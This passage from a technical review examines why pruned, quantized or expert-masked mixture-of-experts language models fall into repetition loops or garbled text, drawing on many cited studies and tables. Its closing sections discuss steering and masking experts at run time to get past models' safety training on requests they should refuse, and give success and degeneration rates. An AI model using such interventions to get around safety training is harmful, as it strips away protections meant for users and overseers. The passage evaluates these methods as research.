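Removing the least-used experts can be even riskier, because a super expert may be critical for only a single token per text. In the labeling task, Qwen3's super experts received between 0.1 and 1.3 times the average traffic. Ali and colleagues compared several ways of choosing experts to remove from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and only selection by frequency removed the more important of its two super experts. Keeping that expert recovered more than 5 points of accuracy, or 83% to 91% of the gap between selection by frequency and their reference method.

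Forcing experts could also disable a super expert by taking its slot. In Mixtral, forcing two other experts in layer 1 would keep the model's only super expert from running. Forcing one would leave the super expert running but could take about half of its routing weight, which would shrink the massive activation. It is unclear how much shrinkage would break the model.

If an intervention leaves the super experts running, something else must cause the damage. In *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) halved the number of experts that process each prompt token, keeping those with the highest weights. The first token's attention, length and largest entry changed by at most 3.2% in both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but DeepSeek's score on short-answer questions still fell by 10.3 points. The reduction also raised the answer's negative log-probability in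 both models. Restoring the super experts wherever the reduction had removed them undid an estimated 1% of that rise in DeepSeek and 8% in Qwen3, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

In the same experiments, Qwen3 relied on the sink much more than DeepSeek-V2-Lite did. Hiding the first token from the end of the prompt and from the answer raised the answer's negative log-probability by 40.6 in Qwen3 but only 1.1 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Hiding a random token had almost no effect in either model. Removing DeepSeek's super experts still does serious harm, so they may contribute something besides the sink, or the sink may matter mainly while the model processes the earlier part of the prompt.

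## How does an error in one layer become a loop or a string of nonsense?

Removing an expert or overwriting a router score changes the vector y that one layer adds to the residual stream. That change reaches the remaining layers for the same token. It also reaches later tokens, because the model generates each token from all the text before it. Researchers have measured most of these steps, but in different models and often with kinds of damage other than removing experts, so the full chain is an inference.

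### From one layer to the next

If the input to the next mixture-of-experts layer changes from h to h + d, its router scores change by Wd. This can change the top-k selection abruptly. Suppose the layer runs the eight highest-scoring experts, and the eighth scores 0.05 points above the ninth. If the change reduces that lead by 0.04, the same experts run, but if it reduces the lead by 0.06, the ninth expert replaces the eighth.

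At such a narrow margin, the two experts have almost equal scores, so the new one gets almost the same weight g as the one it replaces, and y jumps by g(E_new − E_old). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, g is typically about 0.08 for the eighth expert, which limits the jump. In Mixtral, which runs only two experts, the lower-ranked one can have a weight of nearly half, so the same small shift could do more harm.

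The best measurements of such swaps come from quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, making it slightly inaccurate. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, stored OLMoE's weights in 4 bits and found that 6.6% of its expert slots went to a different expert, an average of about half an expert per token in each layer. The average for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.8. Almost all the swaps in OLMoE were between the experts ranked eighth and ninth.

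Most of these swaps came from errors earlier in the model, which altered the routers' inputs. When Sakthivel and colleagues quantized OLMoE but left its routers at full precision, routing still changed about 80% as much as when the routers were quantized too. Quantizing only the first two of the 16 layers produced more than half as much routing change as quantizing all 16, and much of that change must have occurred in layers that still had their original weights.

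*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) also reports that quantizing a model to 4 bits changes the set of selected experts in 40% to 57% of cases, counting each token in each layer as one case. *EAC-MoE* (2025) describes how these changes accumulate from layer to layer. Even with 2-bit weights, though, most of the experts that lost their place did not fall far, and 95.9% of them still ranked in the top 16.

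The evidence for pruning itself is thinner. *TENP* (He, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) reports that removing experts changes how often the router selects the remaining ones, especially in deep layers. Some of this is unavoidable, since the router must send the removed experts' tokens to other experts. But some of the remaining experts stopped being selected at all. If a layer's input is unchanged, removing other experts can only move an expert up the ranking. An expert that loses all its tokens must therefore have received different scores, which suggests that the residual stream changed.

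### How much harm do the swaps do?

In OLMoE, changes in expert selection caused almost none of the damage from 4-bit quantization. Sakthivel and colleagues recorded which experts the 4-bit model selected, then made the full-precision model use the same ones. This raised the average negative log-probability per token by 0.002, only 2.7% of the 0.087 increase caused by 4-bit storage. As a check, they also replayed the full-precision model's own selections, which left the average unchanged.

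Sakthivel and colleagues conclude that the experts are substitutable, because the eighth and ninth do nearly the same work. The eighth expert's small weight would explain the result just as well, and it fits better with Song and Zheng's finding that a replacement's output points in an almost unrelated direction. The experiment also covers only one model with mild damage, so it doesn't show that swaps remain harmless once half the experts are gone or the router is forced to use a particular expert.

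Felicio attributes a somewhat larger share to routing, 7% to 15% of the changed token choices in 4-bit mixture-of-experts models. Most of the damage in both studies evidently travels through the residual stream, as later layers compute with altered inputs. Those layers probably do worse as their inputs become less like the ones they were trained on. The rescaling before each layer corrects the length of the vector but not its direction. However, none of these experiments measured how unfamiliar the inputs had become.

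Stronger rerouting changes what the model predicts. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with the text and weights fixed, adding more noise to the routing pushed the originally most probable token further down the ranking and left fewer of the top 20 candidates the same.

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) found that the choice of experts mattered much more for tokens the model was uncertain about. When the model was already confident about a token, the usual experts gave it a probability of about 99.5%, and the best alternative experts gave it 99.8%. An intervention could therefore leave most words in a sentence unchanged and alter the few where the text could have gone several ways.

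### From a shifted prediction to a different text

A small shift in the predicted probabilities changes the most probable token only where the leading candidates were nearly tied. Felicio measured how often this happens in 802 altered copies of 19 dense models. If p is the original model's probability for each token v in the vocabulary and q the altered model's, the total variation between them is

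TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Averaged over a text, this number was close to the share of positions where the most probable token changed, with a median ratio of 1.05 between the two. Typical 4-bit storage changes the most probable token at roughly 4% to 19% of positions, according to a related conversion in the same study. People use 4-bit models every day, so many of these changes must be harmless, such as "large" in place of "big". With 2-bit weights, the most probable token changed at 94% to 100% of positions.

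These figures come from existing text. In free generation, a changed token stays in the context, and a long reply gives even rare errors many chances to occur. If a damaged model writes a seriously wrong token once in every 1,000 tokens on average, about 37% of 1,000-token replies and fewer than 1% of 5,000-token replies will contain no such error. These percentages are for independent errors. In practice, one error can make the next more likely, or the model can recover.

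Direct evidence of this build-up in altered mixture-of-experts models is scarce. The closest is Lasby and colleagues' finding that merged models drifted further from the original as the reply grew longer, but it doesn't show which early tokens increased the drift.

### Entering a loop and staying in it

Lee and colleagues, who studied pruned dense models, split the risk of repetition into the risk of entering a loop and the chance of staying in it. Their bound is

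P(degenerate text) ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

Here R is the probability that the model ever enters a loop, and ρ is the highest probability, anywhere in the loop, of staying in it for one more step. The exponent ℓ is the number of consecutive steps the model must spend in the loop for the text to count as degenerate.

Small differences in persistence have a large effect because persistence is raised to the power of the number of steps. Over 50 steps, a persistence of 0.90 leaves 0.5% of runs still looping, while 0.99 leaves 60%. Halving the risk of entry would only halve the bound. The bound covers a single entry, so it leaves out the added chance of looping when a model leaves a loop and falls back into it.

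Persistence depends on the sampling method. In top-p sampling, the program keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9, and draws the next token from that set. Let a be the total probability of the tokens in the set that continue the loop, which Lee and colleagues call the loop mass, and e that of the tokens that leave it, the escape mass. Then

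ρ = a / (a + e)

The table gives three invented cases with p at 0.9. In each, one token continues the loop, the second most likely token leaves it, and the remaining probability is spread over many rare tokens. The last column assumes the same probabilities at every step.

| Looping token | Runner-up | Persistence | Still looping after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 0.87 | 0.1% |
| 88% | 5% | 0.95 | 6% |
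| 92% | 3% | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, the looping token reaches the threshold alone. The program discards every alternative, so the model can't leave the loop even though it gives other tokens a combined probability of 8%.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call such a position locked. They also replace Lee and colleagues' bound with an exact product. If a passage has already occurred k times and Qⱼ is the probability of completing one more copy after j copies, the probability of at least m further copies is

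Qₖ × Qₖ₊₁ × … × Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁

Chen and Wang tested eleven models on sentences and other short passages, each repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions measured, but none were without truncation. Loops can still last without a lock, as Qwen3-4B showed when it ran without truncation at a low temperature, which favors probable tokens. It looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 structured replies, nearly as many as the 59 with its default settings.

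Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, makes a loop even harder to escape, because the token that continues the loop needs only a tiny lead over the next most probable one. If their probabilities were 51% and 49%, greedy decoding would never leave the loop, while top-p sampling would leave it almost half the time.

### What pruning does to the repetition rate

Lee and colleagues compared an unpruned Llama model with two pruned versions that they had briefly retrained on instructions and answers. Width pruning removes parts within layers, and depth pruning removes whole layers. Each model continued passages from Wikipedia for 200 tokens. The table gives the share of texts that became repetitive.

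| Decoding method | Unpruned | Width pruned | Depth pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling | 5.9% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 26.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% |

Pruning more than doubled repetition under both methods, though only the pruned models had the extra training, which may account for some of the difference. The decoding method can matter more than pruning, since the unpruned model looped more often under greedy decoding than either pruned model did under sampling.

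Lee and colleagues suggest that pruning makes a model more likely to enter a loop and less likely to leave it. A pruned model gives some probability to tokens that the original would almost have ruled out, and sampling one of these can start a loop. The pruned model may also stop rating several good continuations about equally, as the original did, which leaves less escape mass (the probability of tokens that would break the loop). Lee and colleagues argue that the usual way of retraining a pruned model to imitate the original can add to both problems.

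The persistence measurements used only artificial text, made by repeating a sentence ten times. The pruned model quickly became almost certain of the next word in the repeated sentence. But the test compared pruned models that had been retrained differently, so it doesn't show that pruning itself raised persistence.

Whether a model enters a loop can depend on as few as two tokens. Lee and colleagues took texts from the unpruned model, found where each loop began and changed the first two tokens there, choosing from the model's two most probable candidates. They then let the model continue. With sampling, the share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7%. With greedy decoding, it fell from 26.6% to 10.8%, so about 60% of the greedy loops depended on two tokens that had plausible alternatives. The greedy result is more convincing because greedy decoding without the change would have produced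 the same loop again, whereas sampling again from the same point would sometimes have avoided the loop by luck.

The prompt can also make an intact model loop. When Felicio gave chat models raw text to continue under greedy decoding, 99% to 100% of the continuations from Gemma models and 51% of those from Qwen3-4B were highly repetitive. Loops almost vanished when Felicio put the text in the models' usual chat format.

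### Why attention sustains a loop

As a model repeats a phrase, it assigns that phrase a higher probability. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) traced this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a dense reasoning model. At the start of a loop, the uncertainty of the model's predictions dropped almost to zero. After many repetitions, its internal vectors for a given word were nearly identical from one repetition to the next.

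Duan and colleagues attribute this to V-shaped attention, which concentrates on the attention sinks at the start of the text and on the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are all repetitions, attention draws mostly on repeated text, which makes another repetition more likely. A model without its super experts loses the attention sinks, which might make this worse by sending more attention to recent text, though nobody measured that step in the looping replies.

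*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a repeating pattern can be stable. In most current models, attention between two tokens depends on their query and key vectors and on the distance between the tokens. If the text repeats every 20 tokens, the queries and keys nearly repeat too, and the distances within the pattern stay the same. Each repetition therefore produces almost the same attention weights and output. The model stores old keys and values for reuse, so the repeated ones remain available. Deleting them stopped most loops, which supports the idea that attention to the repeated text helps cause the loop.

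Loops in reasoning can begin before the wording repeats, so a repetition check catches some of them long after the reasoning has stopped advancing. In Duan and colleagues' study, the model often returned to the same few ideas in different words, frequently starting sentences with "But" or "Wait", before it began repeating one exact passage. A detector based on the model's internal vectors flagged 64% to 76% of such loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens in advance, depending on the model. It also wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal replies.

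### Learning errors, training data and copying circuits

The attention account explains how a loop continues better than it explains why the loop starts. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) attribute looping to errors in what the model learned. They found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its greedy replies to competition problems, while the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate looped in only 4%, the rate a perfect imitation would have matched.

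Pipis and colleagues suggest that a model may choose an easy step that makes no progress when it can't identify the useful one. Suppose the training data contains the useful step 70% of the time and a return to the start 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the useful step from four others, it splits the 70% among them and gives each of the five 14%. Returning to the start is then the most probable action, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. They produced such loops in small transformers trained to find paths through a graph.

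Pruning might have a similar effect if it removes the computation that distinguishes the useful step, but this is an inference from the graph experiment, because Pipis and colleagues didn't prune anything. In another version of their task, the models' second choice at a branching point tended to stay the same from one visit to the next, although the models never acted on it. Some persistence must therefore come from the model's learned preferences rather than from errors building up as it reads its own earlier choices.

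Other researchers attribute repetition to the training data. In 2023, Huayang Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on texts with different amounts of repetition and found that more repetitive data led to more repetitive output. On the opposing account, repetition comes from copying circuits inside the network, especially induction heads, which are attention heads that match the current text to an earlier occurrence and make whatever followed it more likely. Vera Zúñiga reviews this debate in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026).

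Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models by starting each from 96 random pairs of tokens. Each model always chose the most probable next token, with only the last two tokens as context. In pythia-160m, 43% of the starts ended in one token repeating forever. In gpt-neo-125m, which is similar in size and was trained on the same text, only 5% did, so data and size alone don't determine the outcome on this test. But the models differed in other ways, such as their training schedules, and the test is weak evidence about normal writing. With 16 tokens of context, the effect disappeared in four of the six models examined.

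The two accounts are compatible, because training data shapes the circuits. In Pipis and colleagues' graph task, making one training example in 1,000 a pure loop was enough to make the model increasingly certain of continuing any loop it began. Training data alone doesn't fully explain why pruned models loop. Lee and colleagues' pruned and unpruned models were originally trained on the same text, yet the pruned ones looped more than twice as often. Unless the brief retraining caused the whole increase, the damage to the network must have contributed. Most plausibly, training gives a model the tendency to continue repetitions, and pruning makes it more likely to start one or less able to stop.

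### Why garbled text needs a different explanation

In a loop, the model puts too much probability on one next token, while garbled text often suggests that the model is spreading its probability over many tokens that don't fit. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that links degenerate text to both extremes, but their formulas describe only loops. A string of unrelated fragments has no recurring passage to enter or leave, so R and ρ don't apply to it.

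The same kind of damage could cause either failure, depending on its severity. If only a little probability shifts to unsuitable tokens, the model occasionally writes one, and may then recover or fall into a loop. If most of the probability shifts, nearly every token is a poor continuation of the one before, and no phrase lasts long enough to repeat. This would explain why repetition in Zhang and colleagues' dense model first rose and then fell as they removed more layers. It is an inference, because they didn't measure where the probability went.

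Garbled text also doesn't require errors to build up. With 2-bit weights, Felicio's models changed nearly every choice even though each prediction started from correct text. Damage that severe can ruin a reply from its first word, whereas a loop needs earlier text to repeat. Garbled text doesn't require uncertainty at every step either, since a model can assign a high probability to a wrong word. Researchers would need to record the model's probabilities along with its text to tell these cases apart.

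## How often does permanent expert pruning break generation?

Models usually still write coherent text after losing a quarter to half of their experts, if the developer chose well which experts to remove and the task resembles the text used to make that choice. Breakdowns can become common when three quarters of the experts are gone, or with far fewer removed if the choice was poor. Most of the evidence is test scores. The few reported rates of looping or runaway answers range from under 1% to more than a third.

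### With half the experts gone

To decide which experts to delete, a pruning program runs sample text, called calibration text, through the intact model and scores each expert. Lasby and colleagues calibrated two very large models on text that included code, tool calls and records of programming agents at work. They then deleted the lowest-scoring half of the experts, as ranked by their method, REAP. The table gives the models' scores in percent before and after pruning.

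| Model | Coding problems | Repairing real software | Tool use | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 → 61.9 | 54.0 → 52.2 | 69.0 → 67.4 | 75.0 → 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.1 → 62.4 | 55.4 → 57.6 | 66.6 → 56.4 | 78.0 → 64.3 |

A model that often fell into loops or nonsense could hardly keep its score on software repair, which takes many steps. The largest losses are mostly on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning. But Kimi-K2's score on multi-turn tool use also fell, from 35.5% to 16.4%, even though the calibration text included tool calls. Smaller models lost more of their coding ability, an average of 6.9% with half the experts removed and 1.9% with a quarter removed.

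In a July 2026 study of coding models, Jha removed up to three quarters of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, then tested both models on short Python problems with reasoning switched off. The table shows the share of problems each model solved on the first attempt after pruning with REAP.

| Experts kept | Qwen3.6, HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6, MBPP+ | Gemma-4, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
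| All | 89.0% | 77.2% | 92.7% |
| 75% | 89.0% | 75.9% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 89.6% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| 37.5% | 86.0% | 73.3% | – |
| 25% | 78.7% | 65.9% | 0.0% |

A pruning method that works on one model can fail on another. When REAP removed half the experts, Qwen3.6 did as well as before on HumanEval+ but lost about 4.5 points on MBPP+, a drop too large to be chance. Gemma lost 16.5 points on HumanEval+ with half its experts removed. When Jha instead kept the half that received the most total weight from the router, Gemma scored 89.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the original. On Qwen3.6, this second method did slightly worse than REAP with half the experts kept, and it broke the model with a quarter kept.

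Outside coding, the damage is much larger. Qwen3.6's perplexity on general conversation more than doubled with half its experts and rose about sixfold with only a quarter of them. Gemma's rose from 26.3 to 91.9 with half its experts, even with the better selection method. Perplexity doesn't measure how often these models would write gibberish in a conversation. The study's only check for loops and empty replies used eight fixed prompts, and Qwen3.6 passed all eight at every level of REAP pruning.

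### Loops with a quarter of the experts left

The cleanest count of degenerate output comes from Jha's November 2026 experiment on Ornith-1.5-122B, an open reasoning model with 256 experts in each of its 48 layers. Jha kept the 64 experts per layer with the highest REAP scores, then tested the pruned and unpruned models on 120 easy and medium competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply.

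| Version | Solved | Reached the limit | Reached it in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experts, 4-bit weights | 110 | 8 | 0 |
| All experts, 2-bit weights | 107 | 11 | 0 |
| A quarter of the experts, 2-bit weights | 71 | 44 | 44 |

The pruned model used 2-bit weights, which could plausibly cause loops on their own. Jha cites a study in which 2-bit weights made dense reasoning models with 8 and 32 billion parameters repeat themselves until they ran out of tokens. If Jha had pruned the original model before quantizing it, the remaining experts might have had different rounding errors from those in the unpruned 2-bit model, and those errors could have caused any difference between the two models.

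Jha avoided this by copying the kept experts and their rows of the router's matrix byte for byte from the unpruned model's 2-bit file. The two models therefore have the same rounding errors in their shared weights and differ only in the 192 experts removed from each layer. Since the unpruned model never looped at the limit, removing those experts must have caused the loops. Pruning raised the rate of these loops by 36.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28.3 to 45.8).

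This experiment shows what pruning does to a model that already has 2-bit weights. Jha didn't test the pruned model at higher precision, so the rounding errors may have made it more vulnerable than pruning alone would have. The experiment also covers only one model and one family of problems. Another model pruned with REAP, GLM-5.2-504B, provides some informal support. Its model card reports about twice the loop rate of the unpruned original.

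The looping replies would probably have failed even with a higher token limit. On another 124 problems, with the limit doubled to 32,768 tokens, 45 of the pruned model's replies reached the limit, and none of them solved the problem. If none of the replies that reached the limit in the first set solved the problem either, then 44 of the pruned model's 49 failures there were loops and five were complete but wrong answers.

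### Pruning compared with quantization

A broader comparison, *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Benazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also found that pruning does more damage than moderate quantization. It tested ten models with pruning, quantization and compression of the keys and values that attention stores, separately and together. The standard pruning setting, which removed about a fifth of the experts with REAP, raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 29% to 138%, depending on the model, while 4-bit weights raised it by 1% to 13%. Adding 4-bit weights to a pruned model usually made little further difference.

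Pruning harmed written answers less than these perplexities suggest. Qwen3-30B-A3B's average over seven tests fell from 81.4% to 77.1%, and Qwen3.6's from 82.6% to 82.0%. Qwen3-30B-A3B dropped from 93.9% to 81.1% on HumanEval but stayed at 84% on school mathematics, where it had to write out its solutions. Benazir and colleagues report scores and perplexity, not how often the text was incoherent, but the mathematics result rules out frequent gibberish on that task.

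### Correct answers become rarer before they disappear

A drop in accuracy can mean that the model can no longer solve some problems, or that it succeeds less often on problems it can still solve. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) distinguished between these possibilities by sampling up to 2,048 answers per mathematics problem and 512 per coding problem.

With half its experts removed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept 92.8% of its single-attempt accuracy, averaged over four tests, and GLM-4.7-Flash kept 75.8%. Over all their attempts, however, both pruned models solved about as many problems as the originals. With 80% of its experts removed, Qwen3.6 solved 27 of 30 AIME competition problems at least once, compared with 29 before pruning. It needed 1,319 attempts per problem to reach 90% of the original model's final total, while the original needed 20. Its average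 answer became slightly shorter, so runaway answers are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

Expert pruning does much less harm than removing the same share of a model's layers. With half its layers removed, Qwen3.6 solved only 9.4% as many problems as the original, even with repeated attempts. One likely reason is that a model with fewer experts still runs the same number of them for each token. Removing half of Qwen3.6's experts almost halved its total size but only reduced the parameters used per token from 2.95 billion to 2.94 billion.

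Gemma-4 was more fragile, and its losses depended heavily on the task. With half its experts removed and 64 attempts per problem, it kept 91.6% of its HumanEval+ score but only 7.3% of its AIME score. With 80% removed, none of its 61,440 answers to the AIME problems was correct. Such a complete failure may well involve incoherent text, but we can't confirm that from the score alone.

Song and Zheng also measured truncation and repetition, but neither is a count of degenerate text. An answer counted as truncated if it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, and some truncated answers were unfinished rather than degenerate. When Song and Zheng doubled the limit for Qwen3.6 with 30% of its experts removed, its single-attempt accuracy on AIME rose by 7.7 points.

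The repetition check flags any answer that contains the same eight-word sequence at least three times. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the share of flagged answers fell from 30.2% to 16.9% after half the experts were removed. The check covers only answers that ended before the length limit, so this drop doesn't show that pruning prevents loops. The check also flags ordinary mathematical writing, including 64.8% of the unpruned GLM's correct, finished AIME answers.

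One of their results can be compared with Jha's. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has as many layers and experts as Ornith and runs the same number of experts per token. With three quarters of its experts removed, its single-attempt accuracy on AIME fell from 65.0% to 53.0%, and its answers to coding problems reached the limit more often. That is a relative drop in accuracy of less than a fifth, while Ornith lost a third of its solved problems. Ornith had 2-bit weights, produced longer reasoning and was tested on different problems, so the comparison can't show why it lost more. But the Qwen result shows that removing three quarters of the experts doesn't always cause frequent breakdowns.

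### Longer answers give more chances to fail

Rasymas and Kvedaras, in *Prune, Don't Merge*, tested pruned models on everyday tasks at a web-hosting company. One task was to write complete HTML email templates, which typically took about 2,700 tokens. They counted the answers that kept repeating text until they reached the 32,768-token limit. The table shows their counts beside Jha's. All the pruned models in it were pruned with REAP.

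| Model and task | Experts removed | Runaway answers before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, email templates | 25% | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) | 14 (0.7%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, email templates | 50% | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) | 102 (5.1%) |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, email templates | 25% | 38 of 2,000 (1.9%) | 32 (1.6%) |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, email templates | 50% | 38 of 2,000 (1.9%) | 226 (11.3%) |
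| Ornith-1.5-122B, programming with reasoning | 75% | 0 of 120 | 44 (36.7%) |

Removing a quarter of the experts had no clear effect on the number of runaway answers, since the increase from 6 to 14 could easily be chance. Removing half multiplied the number by 17 in Qwen3 and by 6 in Nemotron, but about 95% of Qwen3's answers and 89% of Nemotron's still ended normally.

Runaway answers were only a small part of the damage. In Qwen3, the share of templates that passed all the basic format checks fell by 29.5 points, while the share of runaway answers rose by 4.8 points. Templates too wide for a phone screen were a more common fault, rising from 10.0% to 35.1% of answers. Qwen3 also got worse at writing one- or two-sentence descriptions of websites in various languages. Some answers that should have been in another language began with the English word "This" and then switched to the right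 language, as in "This dominio es", which is faulty but still readable. This happened in 17.0% of those answers, compared with 3.3% for the intact model.

The same pruned Qwen3 model kept 99.1% of its average score on three tasks that only required it to classify or copy something. Its score fell by one point on detecting whether a description mentions colors or fonts and by 6.7 points on sorting products into categories, but rose by 4.2 points on copying brand names. Nearly all its answers had the right format, although the company's software enforced the format on two of the three tasks. The website descriptions were about as short as these answers, so the kind of task matters as well as the length of the output.

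Longer replies are probably more likely to loop, because each additional token is another chance to enter a loop. In Jha's experiments, an automatic rule for catching loops stopped replies at a median of about 6,000 tokens, whereas the intact Qwen3.6 averaged 270 tokens per HumanEval+ problem in Song and Zheng's tests. If loops started at a constant rate per token and affected 37% of 10,000-token replies, only about 1% of 270-token replies would loop. This difference in length may partly explain why Qwen3.6 with a quarter of its experts still solved most HumanEval+ problems while Ornith looped so often. However, none of these studies varied answer length while holding the task fixed.

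### Which experts go, and how the developer chose them

Removing a random half of the experts breaks models that still work when the removed half is chosen carefully. Over three random draws, Jha found average HumanEval+ scores of 26.8% for Qwen3.6 and 14.2% for Gemma-4. Randomly removing a quarter can do less damage. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report that this reduced the share of school mathematics problems gpt-oss-20b solved from 88.9% to 78.5%.

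Removing the least-used experts can do as much damage as removing experts at random, but not in every model. Lasby and colleagues found that removing a quarter of Kimi-K2's experts by this rule lowered its coding score from 63.1% to 28.4%, and removing half lowered it to 5.6%. But when Song and Zheng removed half of Qwen3.6's experts by the same rule, the pruned model solved the same 29 AIME problems as the original over repeated attempts. Neither study tested whether the loss of super experts explains the difference.

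Jha's eight test prompts give a rough idea of how often poor expert selections cause loops or empty replies. With a quarter of Qwen3.6's experts left, choosing them with REAP caused no such failures. Keeping the experts with the most routing weight caused two failures, keeping random experts caused five, and keeping the experts most specific to code caused six. But eight prompts are too few to be reliable. Gemma with a random half of its experts passed all eight but solved only 9.1% of the HumanEval+ problems.

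The calibration text can matter as much as the selection rule, as Lasby and colleagues found when they calibrated coding models on general web text. Benazir and colleagues made four versions of Qwen3.6, each with 30% of its experts removed, changing only the calibration text. The version calibrated on web text solved 28.1% of HumanEval problems, compared with 66.5% for the one calibrated on code and 72.0% for the one calibrated on mathematics. All four versions still solved 88% to 90% of school mathematics problems, so the web-text version had not lost the ability to write coherent text. It also did best on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, with 52.4%. Narrow faults, such as writing a program in the wrong format, may therefore explain some of the low scores.

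Jha concludes that deep pruning causes a general loss of capacity, which a better choice of experts can't fully prevent. Failures don't seem to come from losing the specific experts that a problem needs. Jha ran the intact Qwen3.6 over its own solutions and measured how much routing weight went to experts missing from a version pruned to a quarter of its experts. The average was between 49% and 60%, and it was one percentage point higher for problems that the pruned model failed than for those it solved, a difference that could be chance. The pruned model therefore solved many problems on which the original had given about half its routing weight to the missing experts.

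### Running fewer experts per token

Developers can also keep every expert and lower k, the number that run for each token. This speeds up generation but saves no memory. The router can still choose from the full set. Each layer skips only the lowest-ranked experts it would have run, which usually have small routing weights. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, going from eight experts to six would typically remove about 16% of the routing weight.

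In *SafeStart*, a study of this technique's side effects, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) ran about two thirds of the usual number of experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points, even though running fewer experts also lowers the total weight in these models because they don't renormalise their weights. They cite a study of twelve models in which the same setting preserved 98.8% of accuracy on average.

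Running only about half the experts hurt written work more clearly. Models that did this throughout scored 3.6 to 3.9 points lower on school mathematics than when they used all their experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and half of them after that. At least that much of the loss must therefore come from running fewer experts at the start. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show how often running fewer experts makes the text incoherent.

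## How often does masking or steering experts at run time give incoherent text?

Nobody has published how often a masked or steered model gives incoherent text across all its replies. The best available count, which covers two methods on five models, implies that at least a sixth to a fifth of replies were empty, repetitive or garbled, but it used only requests that a model should refuse. Studies that alter a few well-chosen experts on ordinary tasks mostly report readable text.

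### Two opposite reports

Fayyaz and colleagues report that steering had minimal impact on fluency. However, their judge model rated replies to harmless requests on grammar and wording alone, so it could miss loops and irrelevant answers. The ratings also cover a favorable case, because the researchers looked for a number of experts in each model that would change the behavior reliably with little side effect, including on fluency. In the rated settings, they steered at most about 13% of a model's experts, and usually less than 3%.

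Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *RouteHijack*. On seven models, they re-ran this steering method and a method that prunes experts at run time. They write that both disrupt the layer's internal balance, "frequently leading to semantic collapse" and gibberish, but they don't give a count for either method. The remark also comes from their analysis of failed attempts, so gibberish could be common among failures but rare overall.

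The paper's only figure for disordered text comes from a test that left out one part of the paper's own method. For six of the seven models, more than half of the outputs in that test were disordered or unrelated to the request. The method neither prunes experts nor overwrites router scores, so the figure doesn't show how often pruning or steering produces disordered text.

### A count on five models

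*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also re-ran the steering method and a masking method, this time checking the text of the replies. A classifier first counted a reply as a success if the intervention had got past the model's safety training. A program then rejected successes that were empty, repetitive or garbled. It rejected about 44% of the successes with steering, reducing them from 47.1% to 26.6% of all replies. With masking, it rejected about 57%, reducing them from 28.9% to 12.4%.

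| Model | Failed the check, steering | Failed the check, masking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34% | 50% |
| OLMoE | 42% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47% | 73% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 47% | 67% |
| All five | 44% | 57% |

These are shares of the replies first counted as successes. Of all replies, 20.5% under steering and 16.5% under masking were counted as successes and then failed the check. Zhang and colleagues don't report the check for the remaining replies, which make up 52.9% of the total under steering and 71.1% under masking. Those could be clear refusals, gibberish or a mixture. Depending on how many of them were coherent, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 20.5% to 73.4% under steering and from 16.5% to 87.6% under masking. These ranges overlap too much to show which method garbles more text.

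The check rejects replies that are very long, contain many symbols or lack sentence punctuation, so it could reject a sensible answer that is long or mostly code. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often unaltered models fail it. The closest thing to a control is their own method, which doesn't alter the router. Only about 6% of that method's successes failed, so the check doesn't seem to reject ordinary text in large numbers. It probably also passes some bad text. Three of the researchers labeled 150 replies by hand and rejected 34 that had passed both the classifier and the check, largely because the text was degenerate or of little use.

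Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which looks better if the older ones produce incoherent text. They say they used the original work's default settings, but Fayyaz and colleagues didn't test DeepSeek-V2-Lite or publish settings for it. That model has the highest failure rate under steering, but leaving it out would lower the overall rate only from 44% to 42%, so the result doesn't depend on it.

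### Harmless prompts

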